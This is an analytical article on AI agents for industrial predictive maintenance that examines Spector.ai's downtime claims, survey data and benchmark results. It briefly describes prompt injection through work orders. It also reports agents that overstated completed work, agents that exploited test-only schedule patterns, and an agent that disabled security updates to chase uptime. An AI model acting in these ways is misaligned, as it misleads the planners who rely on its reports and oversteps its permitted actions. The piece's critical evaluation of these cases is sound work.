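An agent that can choose its own steps might now look for evidence that distinguishes between the possible faults. Suppose it checks the bearing's temperature and finds a rise that occurs in 80% of worn bearings, 40% of misalignments and 10% of cavitation cases. Repeating the calculation raises the probability of bearing wear to about 92%. This second calculation is valid only if the two symptoms are independent once the fault is known. In a real pump they may not be, since friction can cause both heat and vibration, and 92% would then be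 too high.

The result also depends on the plant's records. Suppose crews had recorded several misalignments as "bearing replaced", and the true priors were 0.3 for bearing wear and 0.5 for misalignment. The same vibration would then make bearing wear only 64% likely and misalignment 30%. The result is also misleading if the real fault, such as a loose foundation bolt, is missing from the list, because the three percentages will still add up to 100%. If the engineers had reserved a prior of 0.1 for "something else", with a likelihood of 0.6, that option would get 13% and bearing wear would fall to about 70%.

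The calculation also assumes that the pump has exactly one fault. Bearing wear and misalignment may both be present, so a good recommendation would include an alignment check even though misalignment ranked second, far behind bearing wear.

O'Donncha and colleagues don't describe such a calculation. In their system, the language model interprets the evidence using a restricted list of failure mechanisms, and its stated confidence follows a majority rule. Spector.ai hasn't published how its agents rank causes. A buyer who sees "81% bearing wear" should therefore ask whether the figure comes from counted faults or from a language model's choice of words.

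### Writing the recommendation

When bearing wear is at the top of the list, the agent retrieves the bearing section of the pump's manual, last spring's work order and the storeroom's stock record. Retrieval usually works by similarity of meaning, so it can return the manual for an older model with a different bearing. Retrieval also exposes the language model to whatever the documents contain. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, warns of prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text from an outside source. In a plant, a contractor who can type into a work order may be able to give the model such instructions.

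The language model then writes up the case. In IBM's system, ordinary code first assembles a packet of evidence containing the machine's details, work-order history, meter summaries, alerts, health scores and possible failure mechanisms. The model must use only that evidence to fill in fixed fields for the machine's overall condition, the reasons, the recommendations and its confidence. This gives it less freedom than an agent that chooses its own queries, but that seems sensible for maintenance because an engineer can check what the model was given.

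Even with good evidence, a model can invent an explanation, such as attributing a bearing's wear to contaminated lubricant when nobody has tested the lubricant. To guard against errors, O'Donncha and colleagues apply explicit rules to the same evidence and compare the resulting label, such as "Normal" or "Needs Attention", with the model's. In a test that used only work orders and basic machine details, agreement rose from 68% to 89% when the prompt spelled out those rules. That measures how well the model follows the rules, not whether the machines needed attention. The researchers write that the system revised or suppressed unsupported conclusions, but the only comparison they explain in detail concerns the overall label, so it could miss an invented cause when the label is correct.

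A useful recommendation also has to address timing, which requires costs and a forecast. Suppose that stopping the pump today would cost $10,000 and replacing the bearing during Thursday's cleaning stop would cost $2,000. A breakdown before then would cost $40,000, and the chance of one is 5%. The expected cost of waiting is

0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $40,000 = $3,900

So the plant should wait, unless a breakdown could hurt someone, a risk this calculation doesn't include. Stopping today becomes cheaper if the chance of a breakdown before Thursday exceeds about 21%. The diagnosis alone isn't enough to estimate that chance, because a bearing that is 81% likely to be worn might last two days or two months. Melamed promises that customers can forecast problems before they occur, but O'Donncha and colleagues describe the aim as interpreting a machine's condition "rather than prediction".

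### Learning from the repair

On Thursday the crew removes the bearing, finds pitted metal and records it. Bearing wear now accounts for six of the last eleven faults, so its prior rises from 50% to 55%. One repair changes the prior little, and a single plant may see only a few faults a year on a given type of pump, so vendors have good reason to want fault records from many plants. CISA and its partners point out that plant owners may not want vendors to train AI on operating data, which can reveal trade secrets, and advise owners to enforce a data-usage policy.

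The repair record is useful only if someone inspects the old part. If the crew replaces a bearing on the agent's advice and closes the job as "worn bearing replaced" without inspecting it, the software will treat its own prediction as a confirmed fault. Over time, its confidence would rise without its accuracy improving. Even an inspection can't show how long the old bearing would have lasted, so early replacement removes some of the evidence needed to test the forecasts.

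IBM's system apparently does little automatic learning of this kind. O'Donncha and colleagues describe an optional field for feedback, and they use disagreements between the model and the rules to improve the prompt. They also report that maintenance staff overrode the system mainly because they had local knowledge or knew of a pending change in operations. Those reasons would be worth recording because they identify facts the agent lacked.

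### Advising, drafting and acting

The same diagnosis carries different risks depending on what the software can do with it. An agent that only advises might report that pump P-101 probably has a worn bearing and suggest replacing it on Thursday. An agent with more authority might put a work order into the maintenance system for a planner to approve, or issue the order itself. One with access to the controls might slow the pump down until Thursday to reduce wear on the bearing.

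Advice is the safest of these, since a mistake has no effect until a person acts on it. O'Donncha and colleagues report that every recommendation in the IBM trials was advisory and the system triggered no automated actions. Leonida describes Augury's agents as supporting "human-approved decisions". CISA and its partners advise plants to put such recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. Their example for predictive maintenance is a system that can read plant data but can't write to it. Engineers monitor its predictions for outliers and log its inputs and outputs. In a separate, fictional business case, a plant wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the main risk is replacing equipment too early. The agencies also caution that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, which can happen even if the software can't control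 the equipment.

Melamed writes that IBM's software will "soon" create or update work orders automatically, with minimal user intervention. A mistaken work order can waste a crew's afternoon, use up a spare part and delay a more urgent job. Having a planner review each draft before it is issued avoids most of this, provided the planner has time to read it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool the agent uses can alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. An agent that writes a work order and also buys the bearing would carry a similar risk. Under this advice, a plant might let the agent draft work orders for certain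 machines but not approve them or spend money. CISA and its partners add that logs should identify the AI separately from human users, so that an engineer can later tell whether the AI or a person ordered the repair.

Changing the pump's speed is riskier because the effect can spread before anyone notices. A slower pump vibrates less but also moves less water, and if that water cools a chemical reactor, slowing the pump to protect its bearing could overheat the reactor. An agent can therefore achieve its goal while causing harm that a sensible operator would have avoided. ASD's ACSC and its partners give a similar example from computing, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

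CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI control of equipment when no human is involved in the decision. Where AI does change control settings, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from a second sensor, or points where an operator must step in. The plant should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. For the pump, a fixed rule in the controller could refuse any speed too low to cool the reactor, whatever the agent requested. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They say these models typically work in a company's business networks, potentially on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines.

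All of this guidance is voluntary, as is the advice three US agencies published in October 2026 on preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

It isn't clear how much authority Spector.ai's agents have. Inc42 writes of "recommendations", which implies that people make the decisions. The trademark applications go further and describe an "autonomous intelligent agent" that acts as a "surrogate for human operators and engineers". But the downloadable-software wording in Gleanmark limits the surrogate to "analytical, diagnostic, and decision-support functions", which don't involve controlling a machine. The phrase "corrective actions" is more ambiguous, because software that generates a corrective action may propose it or carry it out. The applications don't explicitly mention changing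 a machine's settings or rule it out.

A customer could find out whether the agent can control equipment by checking whether its account in the plant's control system can change settings or only read them. With read-only access, the agent can't change a pump's speed, even if the trademark wording allows it. If the account can change settings, the customer should ask which ones, what the limits are on each, and who can switch the agent off.

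## Surveys and arithmetic on the company's downtime claims

According to Inc42, Spector.ai claims that plants worldwide lose an average of $129 million a year through 300 hours of downtime. The company also claims that its products can help cut downtime by more than 95% and can save up to 20% of maintenance costs. Inc42 gives no source for the loss figure and cites no customer or test for the product claims.

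Together, the first two claims imply that each plant would save about $122.6 million a year, roughly eighteen times the $6.7 million funding round that Spector.ai announced in January. A loss of $129 million over 300 hours is $430,000 an hour, and a 95% cut would leave 15 hours of downtime. For a plant that runs all year, availability would rise from 96.6% to 99.8%. If any one of 50 machines could stop that plant, each could stop it for an average of only 18 minutes a year.

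### Where the $129 million comes from

The first claim almost certainly comes from Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2022* (2023), which estimates that an average large plant loses $129 million a year and 25 hours a month, or 300 hours a year, to downtime. It is a brochure for Senseye Predictive Maintenance, a Siemens product that does a similar job to Spector.ai's. Trade sites such as Industrial News repeated the dollar figure. Inc42's article gives the claim without the word "large".

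Siemens conducted 56 online interviews between January 2021 and August 2022 with maintenance, engineering and IT staff at large firms in four sectors: cars, consumer goods, oil and gas, and heavy industry such as steel and paper. Those sectors do not include chemicals or utilities, two of Spector.ai's markets. Siemens then used public data on plants and employees to estimate losses for industrial companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue.

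The firms interviewed already dealt with Senseye, and Siemens accepts that they were probably more interested in predictive maintenance than most. This could bias the estimated losses in either direction, because firms with expensive breakdowns have more reason to talk to a vendor, but firms that already monitor their machines may have fewer breakdowns.

The figures also change oddly between editions. Senseye's *World's largest manufacturers lose almost $1 trillion a year to machine failures* (2021) gives the results of the first edition, which came out before Siemens bought the company. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) seems to be the latest edition as of early December 2026. The last column below is the total loss divided by the loss per plant, which should equal the number of plants.

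| Edition | Interviews | Hours lost per plant per year | Loss per plant per year | Loss across Fortune Global 500 industrial firms | Implied number of plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72 | 323 | $172 million | $864 billion | 5,000 |
| 2022 | 56 | 300 | $129 million | almost $1.5 trillion | 11,600 |
| 2024 | 181 | 326 | $253 million | $1.4 trillion | 5,500 |

Siemens describes the $129 million as a 65% rise in two years, which implies a loss of about $78 million per plant in 2019–20. But the 2021 edition, which covered that period, reported a loss of $172 million per plant.

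The sector figures in the 2021 release suggest an explanation. For each sector, Senseye gives the hours lost at an average plant and across all the Fortune Global 500 firms. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1,190 car plants, 5,000 consumer-goods plants, 4,350 heavy-industry plants and 550 refineries, or roughly 11,100 in all. Dividing $864 billion by that total gives $78 million per plant. So the $172 million seems to be an average over the firms interviewed, while the $78 million and $129 million are averages over all the plants. The first average is higher because car plants, which have by far the largest losses, were a bigger share of the interviews than of the world's plants.

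The 2024 edition seems to have gone back to averaging over the firms interviewed. Its 181 interviews took place between April 2019 and March 2023, so they probably include many from the earlier editions. The loss per plant nearly doubled from the 2022 edition, to $253 million, while Siemens reports that the total fell by 6%. Both could happen only if about half the plants had closed or the method had changed. $1.4 trillion spread over 11,100 plants is about $126 million each, so Spector.ai's $129 million is not obviously out of date, even though the latest headline figure is about twice as high.

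The figure is still a poor guide to what any particular plant loses. In the 2024 edition, a large car plant loses $695 million a year, a heavy-industry plant $59 million and a consumer-goods plant just over $10 million. In a simple average of 56 plants, replacing five consumer-goods plants with five car plants would add about $61 million. Siemens warns that the mix of sectors varied from year to year and that the combined results are only indicative. In the 2021 figures, car plants made up about 11% of the plants but 64% of the losses.

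The losses also include all revenue from goods a plant failed to make, along with idle wages, repair labour, emergency parts and penalties. Lost revenue is usually more than lost profit. Suppose a refinery's output sells for $430,000 an hour and takes $300,000 of crude oil and energy to make. If the refinery stops for an hour and can use that oil later, it loses $130,000 plus the cost of repair and restart.

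A plant with spare capacity can also make up lost hours by running longer afterwards. Siemens argues that most plants in its 2022 edition were running at full capacity and could not. It makes an exception for car plants, which were often idle because they were short of microchips. Car plants also had the largest losses in the survey, at more than $600 million a year each, so the average depends heavily on the sector where lost hours may have been easiest to make up.

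### Other estimates of an hour's cost

A 2023 survey for ABB, a maker of electric motors and drives, found that the median cost of an hour's unplanned downtime was close to $125,000. The research firm Sapio questioned 3,215 people responsible for plant maintenance in eleven sectors, including chemicals, utilities, and oil and gas. At $125,000 an hour, 300 hours would cost $37.5 million, less than a third of Spector.ai's figure.

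A median is less sensitive than an average to a few car plants losing millions of dollars an hour, so it is the better guide to an ordinary customer, which is why ABB chose it. ABB's sample is also far larger and covers more of the industries that Spector.ai sells to. But ABB sells maintenance services and has its own interest in making downtime look expensive. ABB also notes that the figures are questionnaire answers, which nobody checked against company accounts.

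ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* describes a later survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers, which Controls, Drives & Automation's *Study details bottom-line impact of unplanned downtime* (2025) covered that October. Most respondents put the cost between $10,000 and $500,000 an hour, and 7% put it higher. Spector.ai's implied $430,000 is near the top of that range. Copia Automation (2025), which sells software for managing the code that runs industrial machines, surveyed 200 industrial leaders. Top executives put the cost at $4.29 million an hour, but the survey reported a "perception gap" between them and the managers who run the plants, so the estimate may depend a good deal on who is asked.

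The surveys also differ on how often plants stop. In the later ABB survey, only 14% of respondents reported stoppages every week. Siemens reports an average of 25 incidents a month, nearly one a day. Maintworld's *What Unplanned Downtime Really Costs* describes a survey of 600 manufacturers for Fluke, a maker of test instruments. In that survey, 61% had suffered unplanned downtime in the past year, yet 48% reported six to ten outages a week. The 48% may be a share of only the firms that had outages.

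Respondents probably differed in what they counted as an outage. A manager who counts every jammed conveyor will report far more outages than one who counts only the stops that hold up an order. The 2024 Siemens figures give 27 lost hours over 25 incidents, an average of about 65 minutes each. Many of those stops must be shorter than the time it takes to replace a large pump's bearing, and some probably have nothing to do with worn parts.

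### What US factories reported

None of these surveys shows how much downtime monitoring prevents. Thomas and Weiss came closer in a survey for NIST, in which they asked maintenance managers how they looked after their machines and how much production time they lost. They distributed it by post, email and newsletter and at presentations, and respondents answered anonymously. Of the 71 usable replies, 61 came from factories with fewer than 250 employees and only three from factories with 500 or more, so these factories were very different from the plants in the Siemens brochures.

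Thomas and Weiss compared predictive with preventive maintenance by excluding plants where at least half of maintenance was reactive, then splitting the rest into two groups by how much predictive maintenance they did. Predictive work averaged 44% of maintenance among the heavier users and 9% among the lighter users. The heavier users lost 4.4% of planned production time to unplanned downtime and the lighter users lost 5.1%, a difference that Thomas and Weiss give as 15%.

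Applied to 300 hours, a 15% cut would save 45 hours, while the cut Spector.ai claims would save 285. The two figures measure slightly different things. The survey's cost estimates are for 2016, long before anyone sold AI agents for maintenance. The survey also compares heavier use of predictive maintenance with lighter use, whereas a vendor might compare its product with no monitoring at all. A good modern system could cut downtime by more than 15%.

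It could also do worse, because the survey can't establish that predictive maintenance caused the difference. The heavier users shipped an average of $722 million of goods a year, ten times as much as the lighter users. Larger businesses can afford more engineers, newer machines and standby pumps, all of which reduce downtime without any prediction. Less downtime could also make predictive maintenance easier to adopt, since a crew that spends less time on emergencies has more time to set up sensors. Thomas and Weiss also note that a plant may take several measures against downtime at once. A fairer test would be to install monitoring on randomly chosen production lines and compare them with the rest.

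The groups were also small. The percentages in the results fit groups of about 16 and 19 plants, so one or two badly run factories could produce a 15% difference. A later journal article by Thomas and Weiss, *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, tested how much the results depended on particular respondents by recalculating them 10,000 times, each time from a random 75% of the replies. The average difference in downtime was 18.5%. But the heavier users' average downtime ranged from 1.4% to 7.0% of production time and the lighter users' from 2.0% to 8.3%, so the ranges mostly overlap. Recalculating also can't correct for who chose to reply. The article calls the comparison "anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

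The result for downtime that managers blamed on maintenance problems is more favourable to predictive maintenance. Heavier users lost 0.6% of production time to this kind of downtime, and lighter users lost 1.2%. Monitoring should affect it most, so the larger gap would be expected if monitoring works. The same cautions about size and sample apply.

The widest gap in the survey is between the quarter of plants that relied most on reactive maintenance and the quarter that relied on it least. The first group lost 13.0% of production time and the second 4.0%, which is 69% less. For downtime blamed on maintenance alone, the figures were 6.7% and 0.9%, or about 86% less. Neither difference reaches 95%, even though the comparison is between plants at opposite extremes and includes the effects of all their other differences.

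NIST's *Potential Cost Savings as US Manufacturers Spend Billions on Machinery Maintenance* mentions higher figures, with manufacturers reporting 35% to 45% less downtime after improving their maintenance, but adds that such results "do not tell the whole story". Thomas and Weiss cite only one source for reductions in downtime, a 2010 guide from the US Federal Energy Management Program. The maintenance managers they surveyed expected adopting predictive maintenance to reduce downtime by about 17% on average.

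### What a 95% cut would take

Monitoring software prevents an hour of downtime only if several things go right. The fault has to be one it can detect, the warning has to come early enough, someone has to act on it, and the planned repair has to cost less production than the breakdown would have. As a formula:

reduction = D × T × A × H − N

D is the share of lost hours caused by faults that the software can detect. T is the share of those hours for which it warns in time, and A is the share of the timely warnings, weighted by hours, that the plant acts on. When the plant acts, H is the share of the lost hours that it avoids. T, A and H each apply to what is left after the previous step, so multiplying the four shares doesn't assume that the steps are independent. N is the downtime that needless repairs add, as a share of the original total.

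Suppose D is 0.6, T is 0.8, A is 0.9 and H is 0.8. These illustrative values describe a system that works fairly well. Of 300 lost hours, 180 come from detectable faults. The software gives timely warning of faults that account for 144 of those hours, and the plant acts on warnings covering about 130. Planned repairs take up a fifth of that time, so the plant saves about 104 hours, or 35%. If crews also spend nine hours on repairs prompted by false alarms, the saving falls to about 32%.

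If D, T, A and H were equal, each would have to be about 0.987 to reach 95%, assuming no needless repairs. The table shows other cases, all before subtracting N.

| Case | D | T | A | H | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 35% |
| Same, counting only unplanned hours | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 43% |
| Same as the first row, with D from the US survey | 0.317 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 18% |
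| Equal values that give 50% | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 50% |
| Equal values that give 95% | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 95% |

The second row covers the case where a vendor counts only unplanned downtime. Planned repairs then don't count, so H rises to 1, but the reduction is still less than half.

D is the hardest value to raise, because much of it is outside the software's control. Power cuts, late deliveries and operators' mistakes all stop production, and a vibration sensor can't predict them. Thomas and Weiss found that managers blamed maintenance problems for an average of only 31.7% of unplanned downtime, and 21.7% at sites with 100 or more employees. If 31.7% held for one of Spector.ai's customers, software that predicted every mechanical fault could not cut unplanned downtime by more than 31.7%. A 95% cut requires D to be at least 0.95, however good everything else is.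 Maintenance problems may well cause a larger share of downtime in a refinery, where production depends on large machines running continuously, but no refinery answered the survey.

Some mechanical faults also can't be detected, because nobody thought to measure them. *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026) describes a stoppage caused by one such fault. In a plant that runs around the clock, a month is about 720 hours, more than twice the yearly total in Spector.ai's claim, so a single stoppage of that length could outweigh years of successful predictions.

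The formula leaves out the time an agent may save on breakdowns it failed to predict, for instance by finding the cause faster or locating the spare part. In the illustrative case, about 196 hours of downtime remain. If the agent shortened all of those stoppages by a fifth, the total reduction would rise from 35% to 48%. Reaching 95% would mean shortening them by 92%, so that a ten-hour repair took about 46 minutes. Faster diagnosis won't do that when most of the time goes on cooling the machine, taking it apart and fitting the new part.

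### More generous readings of the claim

Inc42 writes that the products "can help businesses achieve" the reduction, which could describe the best result at any customer. The figure may also refer to one type of fault. If Spector.ai counts only downtime from bearing wear on pumps with good sensors, D is 1 by definition. If it also counts only unplanned hours, H is 1 as well, and T and A need to average about 0.975. That average is demanding but believable for a part that wears slowly and shows signs of failure weeks ahead.

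A result like that would be weak evidence about downtime across the whole plant. If bearing wear caused 10% of the plant's 300 lost hours, cutting those hours by 95% would save 28.5 hours, or 9.5% of the total. Inc42's report puts the 95% beside a plant-wide loss of $129 million, which could lead readers to multiply the two. On this reading, doing so would overstate the savings.

The figure could also come from one machine. A compressor's downtime could easily fall by 95%, from 40 hours one year to two the next, without any new software, because serious breakdowns are rare and irregular. Spector.ai could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing which hours it counted, on how many machines, over what period and against what baseline.

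Siemens claims much less for Senseye, a 50% reduction in unplanned machine downtime. That would leave 150 of the 300 hours, ten times as many as Spector.ai's figure would leave. To reach 50%, every step in the formula must have a value of about 0.84, which is optimistic for a whole plant but possible for a set of well-chosen machines. Siemens bases the figure on customers using the software, but doesn't say how many there were, how widely their results varied or what else they changed. The 50% and three other percentages next to it are the same in the 2022 and 2024 editions, so Siemens probably didn't measure the reduction again.

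The wider improvement that Siemens reports is smaller still. According to its 2024 edition, average downtime fell 31%, from 39 hours a month in 2019 to 27, while the share of firms with a predictive maintenance team doubled to almost half. Siemens attributes much of the drop to predictive maintenance. But the 2021 edition reported downtime of 27 hours a month for 2019 and 2020 together. Both editions can be right if downtime was unusually low in 2020, which is possible because many plants closed during the pandemic. Otherwise, much of the improvement may come from a change in how Siemens calculated the 2019 figure.

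A product can be worth buying even if it cuts downtime by far less than 95%. The illustrative 35% cut saves about 104 hours a year, worth $44.6 million at Spector.ai's implied hourly cost and $13 million at ABB's. For a consumer-goods plant that loses $10 million a year to downtime, the same cut is worth about $3.5 million. Even if these figures overstate lost profit several times over, the savings could pay for a lot of software.

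### The maintenance saving

The claim of up to 20% lower maintenance costs is much easier to believe. Siemens claims 40% for Senseye, and NIST found published estimates ranging from 15% to 98%. Spector.ai also says only "up to" 20%, so a customer that saves 3% is consistent with the claim.

The Thomas and Weiss article gives some reason for doubt, because the heavier users of predictive maintenance spent about three times as much on maintenance, relative to the value of the goods they shipped, as the lighter users. A factory shipping $100 million of goods a year would spend $4.3 million at the heavier users' rate and $1.4 million at the lighter users'. Thomas and Weiss suggest that the difference could be the cost of investing in predictive maintenance. It could also reflect the kinds of factory in each group, so it doesn't show that monitoring raises costs. The 15% figure doesn't show that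 monitoring reduces downtime, for the same reason.

The claimed cut in maintenance costs would save far less than the claimed cut in downtime. Siemens assumes that large industrial firms spend about 3% of their turnover on maintenance and lose 11% of their turnover to downtime. On those assumptions, a business with $1 billion in sales would save at most $6 million from a 20% cut in maintenance costs, compared with $104.5 million from a 95% cut in downtime.

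But it is easier to check, because maintenance spending appears in a company's accounts and avoided downtime does not. Alexander Hill, an executive at Senseye who had helped to promote the 2021 downtime survey, made much the same distinction in Automation World's *Find Cost Savings with Asset Intelligence*. He called avoided downtime "cost avoidance", likened savings attributed to it to a wooden nickel, and said manufacturers needed to find real cost savings.

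The two claims are also in tension. To catch nearly every fault, software usually has to raise more false alarms, and each one that leads to a repair adds to the maintenance bill. A plant that spends $10 million a year on maintenance would save $2 million if Spector.ai delivered the full 20%. Needless repairs costing $500,000 would wipe out a quarter of that saving, before counting the cost of the software.

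## Controlled tests of fault detection and maintenance agents

Researchers running a controlled test already know the faults or the right answers, so they can score every system by the same rules and count the faults each one missed. This is hard to do in a working plant. No published test of Spector.ai's product has been found, and F4 Fund's profile lists what the agents do but gives no results. Tests of other systems show how hard the work is and what a buyer could reasonably ask Spector.ai to measure.

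### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, of which 10 are failing. Its software has a recall of 90%, so it raises an alarm for 9 of those 10. It also raises a false alarm for 2% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 20.

precision = true alarms / all alarms = 9 / (9 + 19.8) = 31%

More than two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the software classifies 98% of the machines correctly. That accuracy means little, because software that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the machines correctly and miss every fault.

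Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. Recall is 90% in every row of this table.

| Case | Failing machines per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with rare faults, 2% false-alarm rate | 10 | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| Same plant, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 10 | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Test set that is half faults, 2% false-alarm rate | 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

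Researchers often use test sets with a high proportion of faults because they need enough of them to measure recall. A vendor can therefore truthfully report 98% precision from such a test for a system that achieves only 31% in a plant, where faults are rarer. A buyer who knows the recall and the false-alarm rate can calculate the precision to expect at the plant's own fault rate.

### Scoring rules that flatter weak detectors

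Many tests of anomaly detection score individual readings over time instead of whole machines. Under strict scoring, software should flag every reading taken during a fault. For years, researchers commonly used a more lenient rule called point adjustment, which counts all the readings in a fault as flagged if the software flags even one. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the reasoning is that one correct alarm is enough for an operator to look at the data and find the rest of the fault.

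That is a sensible view of what operators need, but it rewards guessing. Suppose a sensor records 10,000 readings, including two faults of 500 readings each, and a program flags 1% of the readings at random. It flags about 10 of the 1,000 faulty readings and 90 of the 9,000 healthy ones, which gives a precision of 10% and a recall of 1%. Researchers usually combine the two in the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

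F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The random program's F1 is about 0.02. But it has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in a given fault, so with point adjustment it gets credit for about 993 of the 1,000 faulty readings. This raises its precision to 92%, its recall to 99% and its F1 to 0.95, even though its flags are still random.

In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. *Navigating the Metric Maze* reports that random guessing has beaten leading published methods under this rule. One fix it proposes is to calculate precision before the adjustment, which would leave the random program at 10%. Other fixes require the software to flag a minimum share of the fault's readings, or to flag the fault early.

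In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) used six collections of test data to check whether the stricter replacement measures stop random programs from scoring well. With a single run, they mostly do. A random program reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series under the most lenient replacement, and on at most 2% under measures based on precision and recall.

The results changed when Lyu let the random program make several attempts and report only its best score. One replacement measure, affiliation-F1, became easy to game after three attempts. After 41 attempts, the random program scored close to the best real detector on 98% of the series. Scores on the measures based on precision and recall hardly changed, except on one collection. So a vendor's score is hard to interpret unless the vendor also gives the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

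Strict scoring can't make up for flawed test data. *PaAno* (2026) notes that in some common test sets, each series contains only one anomaly, or the anomalies come only at the end. A real pump can develop one fault while recovering from another. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends periodically rerunning comparisons that include random programs, because new detectors and data may reveal new weaknesses in the metrics.

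### Machines the software has not seen

A detector can also score well by recognising the machines it trained on. If researchers cut one bearing's recording into short segments and use some for training and others for testing, the software may learn to identify the bearing instead of the fault. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) introduces NextUnit-Bench, a benchmark designed to avoid this. It combines 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, gearboxes, engines, batteries and oil wells. Most of its tests use machines absent from the training data. Three datasets have no independent machines, so the researchers held back whole operating conditions instead.

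Published methods did much worse under these rules. On one set of bearing recordings, methods with reported accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% reached only 58% to 67%. All of them mistook damage on the held-back bearing's inner ring for damage on the outer ring. However, Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain the data split used in the original work, so part of the gap may come from differences in set-up.

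Their result for simulated jet engines is firmer. Papers on this dataset usually cap an engine's remaining life at 125 cycles before calculating the error, so a method that predicts 125 cycles for an engine with 300 left is scored as correct. With the cap, three of four methods had errors of 14 to 19 cycles, close to their published results. When the researchers rebuilt all four methods to predict the true remaining life, which maintenance planners have to schedule around, the errors were 31 to 37 cycles.

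Chen and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do the modelling themselves. Each agent had two hours to study the training machines and write a program that would then run on the hidden ones. The score was

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − E/B)

where E is the program's error and B is the error of two simple models that nobody had tuned. A score of 50 means that the agent halved the error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 43.0, followed by Kimi K3 with 39.7. Conventional software that searches for a model automatically scored between 11.6 and 18.7. The researchers also had Astra implement 20 published methods, some on several versions of a task. Only 6 of the 30 resulting programs beat Astra's own design.

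This supports Spector.ai's pitch that agents can help train models for a new plant, because it shows that a general-purpose agent can quickly build a useful model for a particular machine. It also suggests that a rival, or a plant's own engineers, could do the same with a commercial AI model. Chen and colleagues tried adding seven toolkits of packaged expertise, including Amazon's predictive-maintenance guide and NASA's forecasting software, and the average score fell by 0.7 points. A large stock of real fault histories might help more, but they did not test that.

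The agents also learned patterns that existed only in the test. In a dataset on air-handling units, the original experimenters had introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule, so agents could infer the answer from the time of a reading, and most of the leading ones did. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores as high as 86 fell to about 18 or less. They kept the dataset because a suspiciously high score on it shows that an agent has learned the schedule.

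Two of the limits they acknowledge matter for a new customer. Their agents always had labelled faults from other machines of the same kind, which a plant with a new type of compressor may not have. Two models small enough to run on a plant's own hardware scored only 14.3 and 16.5, so a refinery that won't let its data leave the site might get much weaker results.

### IBM's test of maintenance agents

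Fault detection is only the first part of what Spector.ai says its agents do. IBM researchers designed *AssetOpsBench* to test agents on more of this work, from finding a machine's records to proposing maintenance work. They developed its 141 tasks with reliability engineers over 18 months. The tasks involve four chillers and two air-handling units from a data centre. Agents can use 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how parts fail, and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years.

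A supervising agent can call on four specialist agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders and have more than 15 tools between them. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several.

One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The records show zero power for the preceding days because the chiller was switched off, so the correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast. This is a good test for maintenance software because a plausible but unfounded number would do more harm than no forecast.

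For each task, the experts wrote a description of a good answer. A language model then compared the agent's work with that description and judged whether the agent had completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the judge because, on a sample of 40 tasks, it agreed more closely with human experts than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. But Maverick was also one of the seven models being tested, and language models can favour their own answers.

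GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of tasks and retrieving the right data in 77%. In those runs, the supervisor called one specialist at a time and read each reply before deciding what to do next. When the supervisor had to write the whole plan first, GPT-4.1 completed only 38% of tasks, and no model completed more than 46%. Diagnosis often depends on what the last check found, so a fixed plan probably suits it badly.

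Work orders were hardest for the smaller models. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B completed 19 of 23 forecasting and anomaly tasks but only 2 of 36 on work orders. The researchers' automated analysis of 881 records of agents at work found 160 cases of poor recovery from an error and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Such overstatements are particularly dangerous in a plant because a planner who reads that a check is complete may not order another.

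Agents also failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. After the researchers let the specialists ask the supervisor questions, Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. The model itself had not changed, so a low score may not be a fixed limit. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. No published results have surfaced for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

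The public tasks cover only cooling equipment at one site, and nobody repaired a chiller based on an agent's advice. The IBM team partly addressed the narrow coverage by adding 162 tasks on other equipment, but it has not released them. Agents completed only 4 of 15 tasks on a train's compressor, while a domain expert judged more than 90% of the answers correct on 42 tasks from a system in live use. Because results vary so widely, a score on one type of equipment is a poor guide to performance on another.

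### Better data and a public competition

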